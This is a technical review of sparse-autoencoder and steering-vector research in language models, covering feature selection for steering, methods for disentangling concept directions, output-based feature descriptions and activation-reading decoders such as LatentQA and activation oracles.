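In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) blame much of AxBench's result on the choice of features. People usually choose an SAE feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Arad and colleagues argue that this finds input features, which detect a concept in what the model reads, whereas steering needs output features, which make the model write about it.

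They first compare a feature's decoder direction with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, and take the 20 best matches as the words the feature stands for. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those words. For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of the 20 words the model now ranks highest. The score is essentially the rise in that word's probability, reduced if the word ranks low.

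One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responded to the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was 0.000005. Steering with this feature at medium strength had no clear effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 that stood for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

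Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma models. High input scores were typical of early layers, high output scores were typical of late layers, and few features had both. Both scores were usually low in the middle layers, where Mueller and colleagues trained most of their SAEs. This might explain some of the poor selectivity, although the output score only counts particular words, so it could miss a feature that changes tense or tone.

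The few features with both scores high seem to promote words that often follow the concept, not just words that express it. One stood for "contact", but steering with it made the model write "lenses" over and over.

Filtering out features with low output scores improved steering on AxBench. The table gives the results for the larger Gemma model.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
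| SAE, unfiltered, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the published AxBench scores. But their own rerun without the filter also scored higher than those, possibly because they sampled different instructions or because the judge's ratings vary. Compared with that rerun, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

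The comparison with other methods is also uneven. Each concept came with one SAE feature, so removing a feature removes its concept from the SAE average, while the other methods' averages include all the concepts. The filter helps in choosing which features to steer with, but not when someone needs a concept whose feature fails the test.

A feature with a high output score may still change other concepts, because the score depends only on the target words. A feature that makes "wonderful" more likely gets the same score whether or not it also changes the tense. Mueller and colleagues tried choosing features by their estimated effect on the final probe instead of by correlation. These features had much larger effects but were slightly less selective on average.

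Two later papers also found better ways to choose features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) came close to LoRA's score on AxBench by using a supervised procedure to select and label SAE features. This shows that SAE dictionaries contain more useful directions than the original benchmark suggested. But finding those directions required labels, and the main attraction of SAEs was working without them.

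*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best for steering. Features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, which suggests combining several of them. This fits the low completeness scores that Mueller and colleagues reported, since a concept spread over ten features is hard to control through one.

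### Steering away from social biases

In 2024 Esin Durmus and co-authors at Anthropic tested whether steering SAE features in a production model could reduce social biases. Arad and colleagues cite the study as evidence of the same gap between detecting and producing, since the texts that activate a feature don't always indicate how it will change the output. Wu and colleagues cite it as evidence that stronger steering gave more control but harmed the model's other abilities.

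Steering a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias could make answers more biased, less biased or just more likely to mention gender. It could also change answers about age or race, which a test with questions only about gender would miss.

### Removing a concept

Steering can also suppress a concept, and SAEs have done better at this. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAE units with the neurons of Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 on five datasets. They scored each unit or neuron by how much its activations differ between concepts, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap. SAE units separated the concepts better than neurons did.

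They then tried to remove concepts by either switching units off or turning them down. Turning them down gave more precise control with SAE units than with neurons. Switching a unit off can be worse because it can also remove information about other concepts. For example, if a unit usually has a value of 5 in texts about sport and 1 in texts about travel, setting it to zero removes some information about travel too, whereas lowering only its high values mostly affects sport.

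Their own method follows this idea. It uses the distribution of a unit's activations for each concept to decide how much to suppress the unit. Of the methods they compared, it raised the model's perplexity the least while still removing concepts effectively. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a small rise means little general damage. But perplexity is averaged over all words, so it could hide a consistent change in one concept. If removing "sport" also made every verb past tense, the model might still predict most words about as well as before.

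### Effects that vary from text to text

All these scores are averages, but steering affects some texts more than others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat, each with its own set of two-choice questions. Earlier work had found that such vectors help on average for many behaviours, but have no effect on some questions and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

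Braun found two signs that a steering vector would be reliable. The differences between paired examples, one with the behaviour and one without, all pointed in a similar direction, and the two groups of examples were well separated along the vector. Both signs are easy to check before steering. When they are absent, Braun suggests that the behaviour probably doesn't correspond to a single direction, and that changing the steering strength won't make the vector reliable.

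He also made vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well. Two vectors with the same effect on the target could therefore have different side effects, and a test that measures only the target would miss the difference.

A more direct remedy is to include the other concepts in the training objective. *RAVEL* (2024), an earlier benchmark, tests whether methods can separate attributes that a model represents together. The most successful method on Llama2-7B was Multi-task Distributed Alignment Search, which searches for representations that are spread over many neurons and meet several causal criteria at once. Mueller and colleagues likewise suggest training features to be independent when someone intervenes on them.

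## Can entangled steering directions be split into separate ones?

A steering vector alone doesn't contain enough information to determine how to split it correctly. Suppose the direction for writing about disease is (1, 0), the direction for writing about research is (0, 1), and a vector meant to make text more medical is (1, 1). That vector is the sum of the two directions, but it is also the sum of (0.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5), each of which mixes disease with research. To choose between such splits, researchers have used information from pairs of texts, the individual activations that go into an average, concept labels and a model's answers.

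### Pairs of texts that share some concepts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train an autoencoder on differences between activations instead of on the activations themselves. They adopt the linear representation hypothesis, h = Σ cᵢaᵢ, where cᵢ is the value of concept i and aᵢ is its direction. Subtracting the activations of two texts then gives

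h̃ − h = Σ (c̃ᵢ − cᵢ)aᵢ,

and every concept with the same value in both texts drops out. One of their examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The shape and the object drop out, which leaves three changes. Nobody has to say which concepts changed.

Subtraction also makes superposition less of an obstacle, because the method only has to separate the concepts that change in at least one pair. If the pairs vary 20 concepts, it needs 20 linearly independent directions, no matter how many other concepts the model stores.

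The encoder and decoder are both linear, apart from offsets, and the units can take negative values because a concept can change either way. If δ is the difference between two activations and δ̂ its reconstruction, training minimizes

E‖δ − δ̂‖², subject to E[number of nonzero units] ≤ β.

Here β limits how many units the autoencoder may use for an average pair.

A hypothetical example with three pairs, all starting from "The soup tastes awful", illustrates what the limit does. Past tense adds 1 to the tense value, "wonderful" adds 1 to the sentiment value, and "fine" adds 0.5 to the sentiment value. A clean autoencoder has a tense unit and a sentiment unit, while a mixed one replaces the sentiment unit with a joint unit that raises tense and sentiment equally.

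| Second text | Change in tense and sentiment | Clean units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup tasted awful | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| The soup tastes wonderful | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| The soup tasted fine | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Both autoencoders reconstruct all three differences exactly, but the clean one uses four nonzero values in total and the mixed one uses five. A limit of β = 4/3 nonzero values per pair on average therefore allows only the clean one. Steering with the mixed autoencoder's joint unit would change the tense along with the sentiment.

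### What the guarantee requires

Joshi and colleagues prove that each decoder direction matches one concept, up to order and scale. This is a stronger guarantee than the repeatability that Nelson and colleagues sought without pairs or labels, since two runs could learn the same mixture of concepts. Without the sparsity limit, the proof only shows that the learned directions are linear mixtures of the right ones, so steering along any one of them could change every concept that varies.

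The proof assumes that the model stores concepts linearly and that the directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent. It also assumes the right number of units and a β equal to the true average number of changes. Finally, for each concept, every other concept must change in at least one pair that leaves that concept unchanged. Pairs can still differ in most concepts. With voice, tense and sentiment, for example, every pair could change two of the three, as long as all three combinations occur. If tense and sentiment always changed together, the method couldn't separate them.

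The last assumption, that changes come in a continuous range of sizes, is harder to accept for language. If the third text in the example were "The soup tasted wonderful", its change would be (1, 1), which the mixed autoencoder can describe with the joint unit alone. Both autoencoders would then use four nonzero values, and the constraint would no longer favour the clean one. Joshi and colleagues show in an appendix that changes with only finitely many possible values violate the assumption. Past tense and grammatical gender seem closer to this kind of change than to a continuous one.

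In practice, they also replace the number of nonzero units with the sum of the units' absolute values, because a count has no useful gradient. The sum can break the tie in the example, but like the L1 penalty of an ordinary SAE, it favours clean units over rotated ones only if changes are rare enough. For two concepts that change by exactly 1 along perpendicular directions, it favours clean units only if fewer than about 41% of the pairs change both concepts.

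Joshi and colleagues say that people could build pairs by drawing any two texts from an ordinary collection. Such pairs would be easy to collect, but two random sentences may differ in hundreds of ways, and almost every concept would vary somewhere in a large collection. The varying concepts could then outnumber the coordinates, in which case the guarantee would fail. The team's experiments on language models used existing or purpose-built contrastive pairs.

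### How well the pairs worked

On artificial data that satisfied the assumptions, the method recovered ten concepts almost perfectly, even when up to seven of them changed in a pair. Its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.993, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.769 for an affine baseline.

The language tests used activations from the last layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. One test used pairs of words, such as "brother" and "sister", that differed in gender, in language (English or French) or in both, with equal numbers of each kind. In another, each pair was a translation between English and either French or German. The table gives the MCC on Gemma, with an SAE from the public Gemma Scope collection and a labelled linear probe for comparison.

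| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Translation into French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthful and false answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Flattering and neutral answers | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The method's advantage was largest on the two kinds of translation, which Joshi and colleagues designed to be correlated. On Pythia the advantage almost disappeared, with the method scoring 0.71 and a public SAE 0.70. The word collections had only about 100 to 200 examples each, and some of the data sets varied only one concept, which left the method nothing to separate. The gender and language pairs most closely match the problem the method is meant to solve, and the gain on them was modest.

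The theory also requires as many units as there are concepts that vary, and nobody knows that number for ordinary text. With the right number, the MCC on the gender and language pairs was 0.99. With more units it fell to 0.70, although the steering vectors were closer to the correct directions. Joshi and colleagues say they don't know whether the fall means the units became more entangled.

For steering, they mostly compared vectors rather than texts. They took new pairs that differed in one concept and measured the angle between the steering vector and the actual difference in activations. The sparse shift vectors were generally closer to that difference than those of the other SAEs, especially on the two-concept data. An English-to-French vector learned from words for occupations also transferred to words for household objects. This is a sensible test of whether the vector contains only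 language, because a vector that also encoded occupations should work less well on household objects.

They tested steering on generated text for only one concept, gender. They chose the unit that correlated best with gender labels and added its direction at Gemma's last layer, so this step did need labels. Feminine pronouns became dominant at a lower steering strength than with the Gemma Scope SAE.

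The published samples suggest that steering changed more than pronouns, in ways a pronoun count would miss. For the prompt "The CEO of the tech startup announced", the CEO resigned, retired or left in nine of the twelve steered continuations and in none of the three unsteered ones. Grammar may explain part of this, since "resignation" is a natural word to follow "announced her". At the highest steering strength, one continuation about a physicist began in Japanese.

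### Taking apart an average

A difference-in-means vector is an average, so it loses the variation between examples that could show what it consists of. Suppose half the medical texts in a collection are about disease and half are about research. With one coordinate for each subject, the average difference from ordinary text is (0.5, 0.5), but the individual differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A method that uses the individual differences can therefore separate the two subjects.

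Hiramatsu and colleagues build on this with a method called Steering Vector Dissection. In their medical example, the positive texts are questions and answers from PubMedQA, a biomedical collection, and the negative texts come from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. They sampled 8,192 examples from each and recorded the activation at every token of the answers.

These texts don't come in pairs, so the method pairs their activations. For each medical activation, it finds the general activation in the same batch with the highest cosine similarity and subtracts it. Suppose an activation has two numbers for the current word and one for medical context. The activation for "the" in a medical text might then be (3, 0, 1). In general texts, "the" is (3, 0, 0) and "runs" is (0, 3, 0). The medical "the" has a similarity of 0.95 with the general "the" and 0 with "runs", so the method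 subtracts the general "the", which leaves only the medical context, (0, 0, 1).

A small SAE then learns to rebuild the differences from 16 directions, using an average of four for each difference. This BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so some differences can use more directions than others. Hiramatsu and colleagues left out the decoder's constant offset and didn't centre the data. Otherwise the offset could absorb the average difference, which is roughly the vector they wanted to split, and the 16 directions would describe only departures from it. When they passed the original steering vectors through the trained SAEs, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals and used 9 to 14 of the 16 directions.

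To name a direction, they steer the model with it on ten general instructions and ask a language model what changed, so the name describes what the direction makes the model write. Descriptions of ordinary SAE features usually come from the texts that activate them, but Arad and colleagues found those texts to be a poor guide to steering.

Language-model judges then drop any direction whose name is unrelated to medicine or whose effect on 128 further instructions doesn't match its name well enough. Finally, several judges vote on which of the remaining directions represent distinct concepts. For layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, this left four directions: cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatment, research studies, and diseases and their complications.

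### Was it the autoencoder or the filter?

Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how consistent each direction's effect was. They steered the model on 128 new instructions, had a judge name the most prominent concept steering introduced each time, and computed the average similarity between the names. With the original vector at layer 20, the most frequent name was "mouse model", which appeared four times, and nearly all the others appeared once. With the cell-signalling direction, most names were variations on the same subject.

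They ran the same test with two substitutes for the SAE. One was singular value decomposition (SVD), which, much like PCA, finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the differences as possible. The other was 16 individual differences picked at random. The table gives the average scores on the medical data, with the number of surviving directions in brackets.

| Model and layer | Original vector | SAE | SVD | Random differences |
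|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.396 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.452 (3) | 0.187 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.554 (5) | 0.249 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.325 (1) | 0.389 (2) |

The SAE's directions were more consistent than the original vector in all four cases. After filtering, even random differences were more consistent than the original vector in three of them, so the filter accounts for some of the improvement. SVD scored higher than the SAE in three cases, so sparsity isn't necessary for a consistent direction. However, some of the SVD directions that passed the filter were about climate change or neural networks, while all of the SAE's were about biology, medicine or research.

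With a different random seed, the SAE produced six, six, three and four surviving directions, on broadly the same subjects. Hiramatsu and colleagues don't claim that their way of dividing the vector is the only correct one. They also clarify in a footnote on the word "disentangle" that they don't claim strict disentanglement.

The score couldn't show whether each direction changes only one concept. The judge named only the most prominent new concept, so a disease direction that also made every answer more formal would score just as well as one that didn't. The directions also have distinct effects partly because the judges threw out those that overlapped. The steering was strong, with an added vector 60% to 120% as long as an average activation, so the main effect may have made weaker side effects hard to see.

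On a second data set, which contrasts safe and unsafe answers, the SAE's directions were again more consistent than the original vector in most cases. Removing one component from that vector changed the model's behaviour in some cases.

No theorem covers this method, because nearest-neighbour matching doesn't ensure that the pairs vary in the ways Joshi and colleagues' proof requires. If the medical texts mentioned treatment whenever they mentioned disease, the SAE could learn one direction for both.

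### Tying a unit to a label

Guided sparse autoencoders, a 2025 variant, use labels to train a chosen unit to represent a concept such as tense, so nobody has to search for that unit afterwards.

However, a label identifies only what activates the unit, and the unit's effect in steering depends on its decoder direction. Suppose a unit tracks past tense perfectly, but past-tense sentences in the training data are more often positive than other sentences. If no other unit tracks sentiment, the decoder direction that best reconstructs the activations is the difference in means between past-tense and other sentences, which includes some of the sentiment direction, as it did for the unbalanced reviews. If a second unit tracked sentiment accurately, the best direction for the first would contain only tense.

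### Using the model's answers

*Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, replaces concept labels with information about the model's behaviour. In its running example, a model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to predict yes for well-paid occupations and no for badly paid ones. For occupations in between, it predicts yes more often for men than for women. The probability of a yes therefore falls into four classes, which a researcher can see without knowing that gender and occupation produce them.

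The method trains a small network to turn the model's last-layer activation into a few numbers, two in this case. A simple classifier has to predict the class of answer from these numbers. For any two classes, the method also searches for a pair of examples, one from each class, that differ in only one of the numbers. This assumes that changing a single concept is sometimes enough to change the answer.

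Suppose a code stores gender as 1 for men and 0 for women, and stores a medium-paid occupation as 1. Men in such occupations have the code (1, 1) and women have (0, 1), so only gender differs. A mixed code could store the sum and the difference, which would give the men (2, 0) and the women (1, −1). Both numbers then differ, so changing a single number can't turn one code into the other, and the training loss penalizes the mixed code.

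Goyal and colleagues prove that the learned numbers match the true concepts, up to order and scale, under two assumptions. The log-probability of each class must depend linearly on the concepts, apart from a term that all the classes share. And for every concept, there must be two classes that differ only in that concept. If gender did not affect the model's output, no two classes would differ only in gender, and nothing would lead the method to find it. This restriction is deliberate, since the aim is to find only the concepts that affect a particular behaviour.

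They tested the method on real biographies but simulated the answers from the known gender and occupation, so the assumption about classes held by design. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's scores for disentanglement (each number tracks one concept), completeness (each concept has one number) and informativeness.

| Method | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
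| Reconstruction and prediction, without the one-change rule | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Two SAE features that best predict the answer, best layer | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The middle row is the most useful comparison because it leaves out the rule. The two numbers still contained most of the information about gender and occupation, but they mixed the two attributes almost completely. The rule therefore produced the separation, as the theory predicts.

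Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with SAEs is less fair, because the SAEs were not trained to predict the answers. When they used labels to choose the best SAE feature for each concept, the SAEs' disentanglement rose to 0.76 in the best layer.

The researchers also applied the method to real answers by sorting prompts according to how likely Llama was to refuse them. The two learned numbers appeared to track how harmful a prompt was and what it was about. Nobody knew the true concepts, so the evidence for this is a plot and their interpretation of it.

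They did not change an activation and let the model continue running in any of these experiments. They leave steering to future work, so their results are about codes that are disentangled for reading activations.

### Evidence from several concepts at once

The three methods with published tests described above differ in what they need and in how closely anyone has checked their side effects.

| | Sparse shift autoencoders | Steering Vector Dissection | Causal differentiating concepts |
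|---|---|---|---|
| Information added | pairs of texts that share some concepts | texts with and without a broad property | classes of model answers |
| Guarantee | one direction per varying concept, if the assumptions hold | none | one number per concept, if the assumptions hold |
| Language models tested | Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-70M, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | DistilBERT, Qwen-7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
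| Several concepts at once? | yes for reading; for generated text, only in the test by Mueller and colleagues | several directions, but only the main effect of each | yes for reading, with two known concepts |
| Evidence of selective control | vectors close to single-concept differences; average selectivity of 0.29 to 0.50 in the outside test | consistent main effects | none |

The theorem assumes changes that vary continuously in size. The outside test in the table, by Mueller and colleagues, used on–off concepts such as tense and voice, so it doesn't refute the theorem.

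A similar test would be easy to run on the medical directions. Hiramatsu and colleagues' judge already labels every steered answer with one concept. It could instead rate each answer for cell signalling, treatment, research and disease, and for something unrelated such as formality. If the disease direction raised only the disease rating at a moderate steering strength, that would be direct evidence that the method had separated the controls.

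## Do these codes explain features as well as steer them?

Hiramatsu and colleagues named each medical direction after what it made the model write. Users can learn from such a name what steering will do, but not which texts activate the direction when the model isn't being steered. To explain a feature fully, we need to know both what activates it and how it affects the output.

An InfoGAN code can be explained only by its effect on the image, which a traversal shows. The program draws the code's value at random, so nothing in an image makes it active. In a language model, the text determines how active each feature is. The usual labels for SAE features mostly describe the texts that activate them and leave out what the features do.

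### Labels from activating texts

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, trace automated labelling to a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. Researchers usually run the model on a large collection of texts and record how active the feature is at every token. They pick the texts with the highest activations, often adding some with weaker ones, and show them, with each token's activation, to a second language model, which writes a short description of the feature.

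To score the description, they give it to a judge model with new texts, and the judge predicts which texts will activate the feature. If the judge is right about 12 of 14 texts, the score is 0.86. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead have a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. They take the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passes if the average is higher for the first five.

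Labels made this way can be too narrow or too broad. A LessWrong post, *automating interpretability with agents 2*, attributes this to relying on the strongest examples, which leaves out weaker activations and texts that don't activate the feature. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, also responded weakly to other bridges, which its strongest examples alone might not have shown. Even a perfect score would show only that the label predicts when the feature is active.

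### Labels from the words a feature promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues add two ways to describe a feature by its output. The first compares the feature's vector v with every stored token vector, the same comparison that Arad and colleagues use in their scores:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v).

W_U contains the stored token vectors, LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step, and w has one score per token. A language model then summarizes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. Computing the scores takes one matrix multiplication and no texts, but this method ignores the layers between the feature and the output. The second method includes those layers. It sets the feature to a high value on 32 random passages, averages the change in each token's score, and has a language model summarize the tokens that changed most.

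Feature 5635 in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B shows how much the descriptions can differ. The texts that activate it led to the label "References to political events and milestones." The tokens closest to its vector concern days, weeks, weekends and months, and amplifying it mainly promotes words for weeks and weekends. Someone who amplified it to make the model write about politics might get text about weekends instead. Together, the descriptions suggest that the feature helps the model name a period of time in political news, as in "election week", though Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test that reading. The descriptions fit together more clearly for another feature, which was active in sentences about business competition and promoted "war", as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

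To test whether a description fits a feature's effect on the model's output, they amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives the share of descriptions that passed each test, for SAEs on the feed-forward steps of Llama 3.1 8B and on the full activations of GPT-2.

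| Basis of the description | Llama, input test | Llama, output test | GPT-2, input test | GPT-2, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4% | 49.6% | 44.4% | 44.1% |
| Tokens closest to the vector | 20.2% | 48.2% | 23.7% | 42.8% |
| Tokens that amplification changes | 25.4% | 53.1% | 25.4% | 43.4% |
| All three, from the combined raw data | 62.7% | 51.6% | 60.4% | 47.2% |
| All three, descriptions joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% | 42.4% | 46.9% |

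Activating texts clearly gave better descriptions of what activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the output-based methods described effects better, but in these two sets of SAEs the differences on the output test are within the margin of error. The output-based methods had a clearer advantage on Gemma-2, where combining methods also improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. In the table, the best combination gains 6 and 16 percentage points on the input test but only 2 to 3 on the output test.

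Most effects remained poorly described. If the judge always picks correctly when a description fits and guesses otherwise, a pass rate of 55.5% means the descriptions fit only about a third of the features.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared two labels for each of 100 Gemma-2 features, one from activating texts (the input label) and one from the closest tokens (the output label), using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of features. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output label was a broader version of the input label, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

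Output-based labels can also help find activating texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma-2 features that had never been active in a public database and built prompts from the words each feature promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the features from SAEs on full activations, but only 9% of those from SAEs on feed-forward steps. Some of the units that Templeton and colleagues counted as inactive might also respond to texts outside their sample.

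### Do more interpretable autoencoders steer better?

If labels from activating texts often miss a feature's effect, a high score for such labels should be a poor predictor of how well steering works. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. They measured interpretability by how accurately a judge predicted which texts would activate a feature, and steering by AxBench's score from 0 to 2, averaged over 100 features per SAE.

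They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. A pair of SAEs agrees if the more interpretable one also steers better, and, apart from a correction for ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If no pairs were tied, this would mean the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

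The association was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs (about 50 active units per token). Among SAEs of equal sparsity, it averaged 0.17, with an interval that included zero. Differences in sparsity that affect both scores may therefore explain some of the overall association.

To find the features that steer best, Wang and colleagues then measured how much amplifying each feature changes the model's confidence in its next token, using −log p for the most likely token. If amplification raises that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the value falls from 0.69 to 0.22. They ranked features by the size of this change, in either direction, and for each SAE kept the group that steered best.

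| Model | All features | Filter of Arad and colleagues | Confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% advantage over the earlier filter, which is the average gap between the two filters' percentage gains over unfiltered SAEs. Comparing the filters' scores directly gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%.

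After filtering, τ fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict steering among the most useful features. But they compared the steering score of the selected features with the interpretability score of the whole SAE, so the result doesn't show whether the selected features themselves have good labels. It is still good evidence against choosing an SAE for steering by its interpretability score.

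### What removing a feature does in different texts

A label for a feature's effect is most useful if the effect is much the same every time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). For each feature, they take up to 64 texts in which it is active. They rebuild the activation with the SAE, run the rest of the model, and record the score of every token in the vocabulary. Then they repeat the run with that one feature set to zero:

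Δ = scores without the feature − scores with it.

Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction, so its errors don't count as effects of the feature. Each text gives one vector Δ. FEGA scales these vectors to length one and averages the dot products of all pairs. An average near 1 means removing the feature pushes the output in nearly the same direction every time. When the average is low, further tests check whether the effects point both ways along one line, form a few clusters, or stay within a few dimensions.

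The experiments used three SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and two groups of features. Value-like features are tied to fixed information and came from a task about which country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying an earlier word. They came from four tasks with examples or rules in the prompt. The table counts a feature once for each task in which it was selected.

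| Pattern of effects | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Low-dimensional structure | 2,032 (19%) | 3 (1%) |
| One line in both directions, or clusters | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24%) | 74 (31%) |
| No pattern assigned | 5,960 (56%) | 159 (67%) |
| Total analysed | 10,632 | 239 |

Features without a consistent direction can still matter. Removing nine pointer-like features together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. The lack of a consistent direction makes sense for an operation like copying, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to promote a different word each time.

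Some features that steer well would also fail this test. Suppose removing a past-tense feature after "The soup" raises "tastes" and lowers "tasted", while removing it after "The dog" raises "barks" and lowers "barked". The two changes have a dot product of zero because they affect different tokens, even though only the tense changed each time. FEGA measures whether a feature affects the same words each time, so a scattered result doesn't rule out a consistent effect on a concept.

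The value-like group may also be quite mixed. The selection procedure picked 12,900 units from one SAE, about a fifth of its dictionary, and many of these may have little to do with countries in particular.

### Asking questions about an activation

All these methods describe one feature at a time from a fixed list. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first circulated in 2024) instead trains a language model, called the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The decoder starts as a copy of that other model.

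In one of the 16,732 training examples, the original model receives the prompt "Be a pirate. What color is the sky?" The program records the model's activations at layer 15 and inserts them into the decoder's input, followed by a question about the model's goal. Fine-tuning makes the decoder more likely to give an answer that a third language model wrote, in this case "To sail the Seven Seas." In some examples, the decoder gets only the activations from the question about the sky, so it can't rely on the activations from the pirate instruction itself.

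The same decoder can steer. The experimenter chooses a question and the answer it should have, such as "Is the model biased?" and "No". The gradient of the answer's log-probability then shows how to change the activation h:

h ← h + η ∇ₕ log p(answer | h, question),

where η sets the step size. In practice, Pan and colleagues pass this gradient back to the original model's weights, so the result is a fine-tuned model and not a steering vector.

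The test used pairs of sentences that differ in whether they contain a stereotype. Steering reduced the share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence from 64.3% to 60.9%, where 50% would mean no overall preference. An ordinary fine-tuning method, which needed labelled examples of bias, resulted in 61.7%, so the two were about equally effective.

A decoder can answer questions about concepts that no SAE unit or steering vector covers. However, a fixed code lets the user hold some units constant while changing others. With separate units for tense and sentiment, for example, we can change only the sentiment unit and measure both properties. When LatentQA steers sentiment, its gradient follows whatever change makes the chosen answer more likely, and the objective doesn't penalize a change in tense. We could extend the objective with a question about tense and its original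 answer, but this would protect only the properties that someone thought to ask about.

The decoder's answers are also hard to trust because it has knowledge of its own. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary model the original text and the question, with no activations. On six kinds of factual question that Pan and colleagues had used, the ordinary model averaged 64%, the same as the trained decoder. With a second model family, the ordinary model scored 68% and the decoder 61%. Good scores on these questions therefore don't show that a decoder has read anything beyond the input text. In another test, decoders with knowledge the original model lacked made up answers from their own knowledge.

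Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a more varied set of about a million examples and tested them on information that the text doesn't contain. They used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. Such decoders can therefore sometimes recover information that isn't in the input text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still cites the decoders' ability to reconstruct the text as a reason they are hard to evaluate.

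### Does steering show what a vector represents?

Pan and colleagues argue that successful steering makes it more likely that their decoder reads concepts correctly. Naming a vector v after what it makes the model write relies on a similar inference, that v represents X because steering with v produces X.

This inference can fail when the steering is strong. Suppose the value of v stays between 0 and 1 in ordinary text, and a later unit computes max(0, value − 3) and promotes the word "bridge". The unit outputs 0 on all ordinary text, so the model never uses v to write about bridges there. If an experimenter adds 5 to a value of 0, the unit outputs 2 and the model starts writing about bridges.

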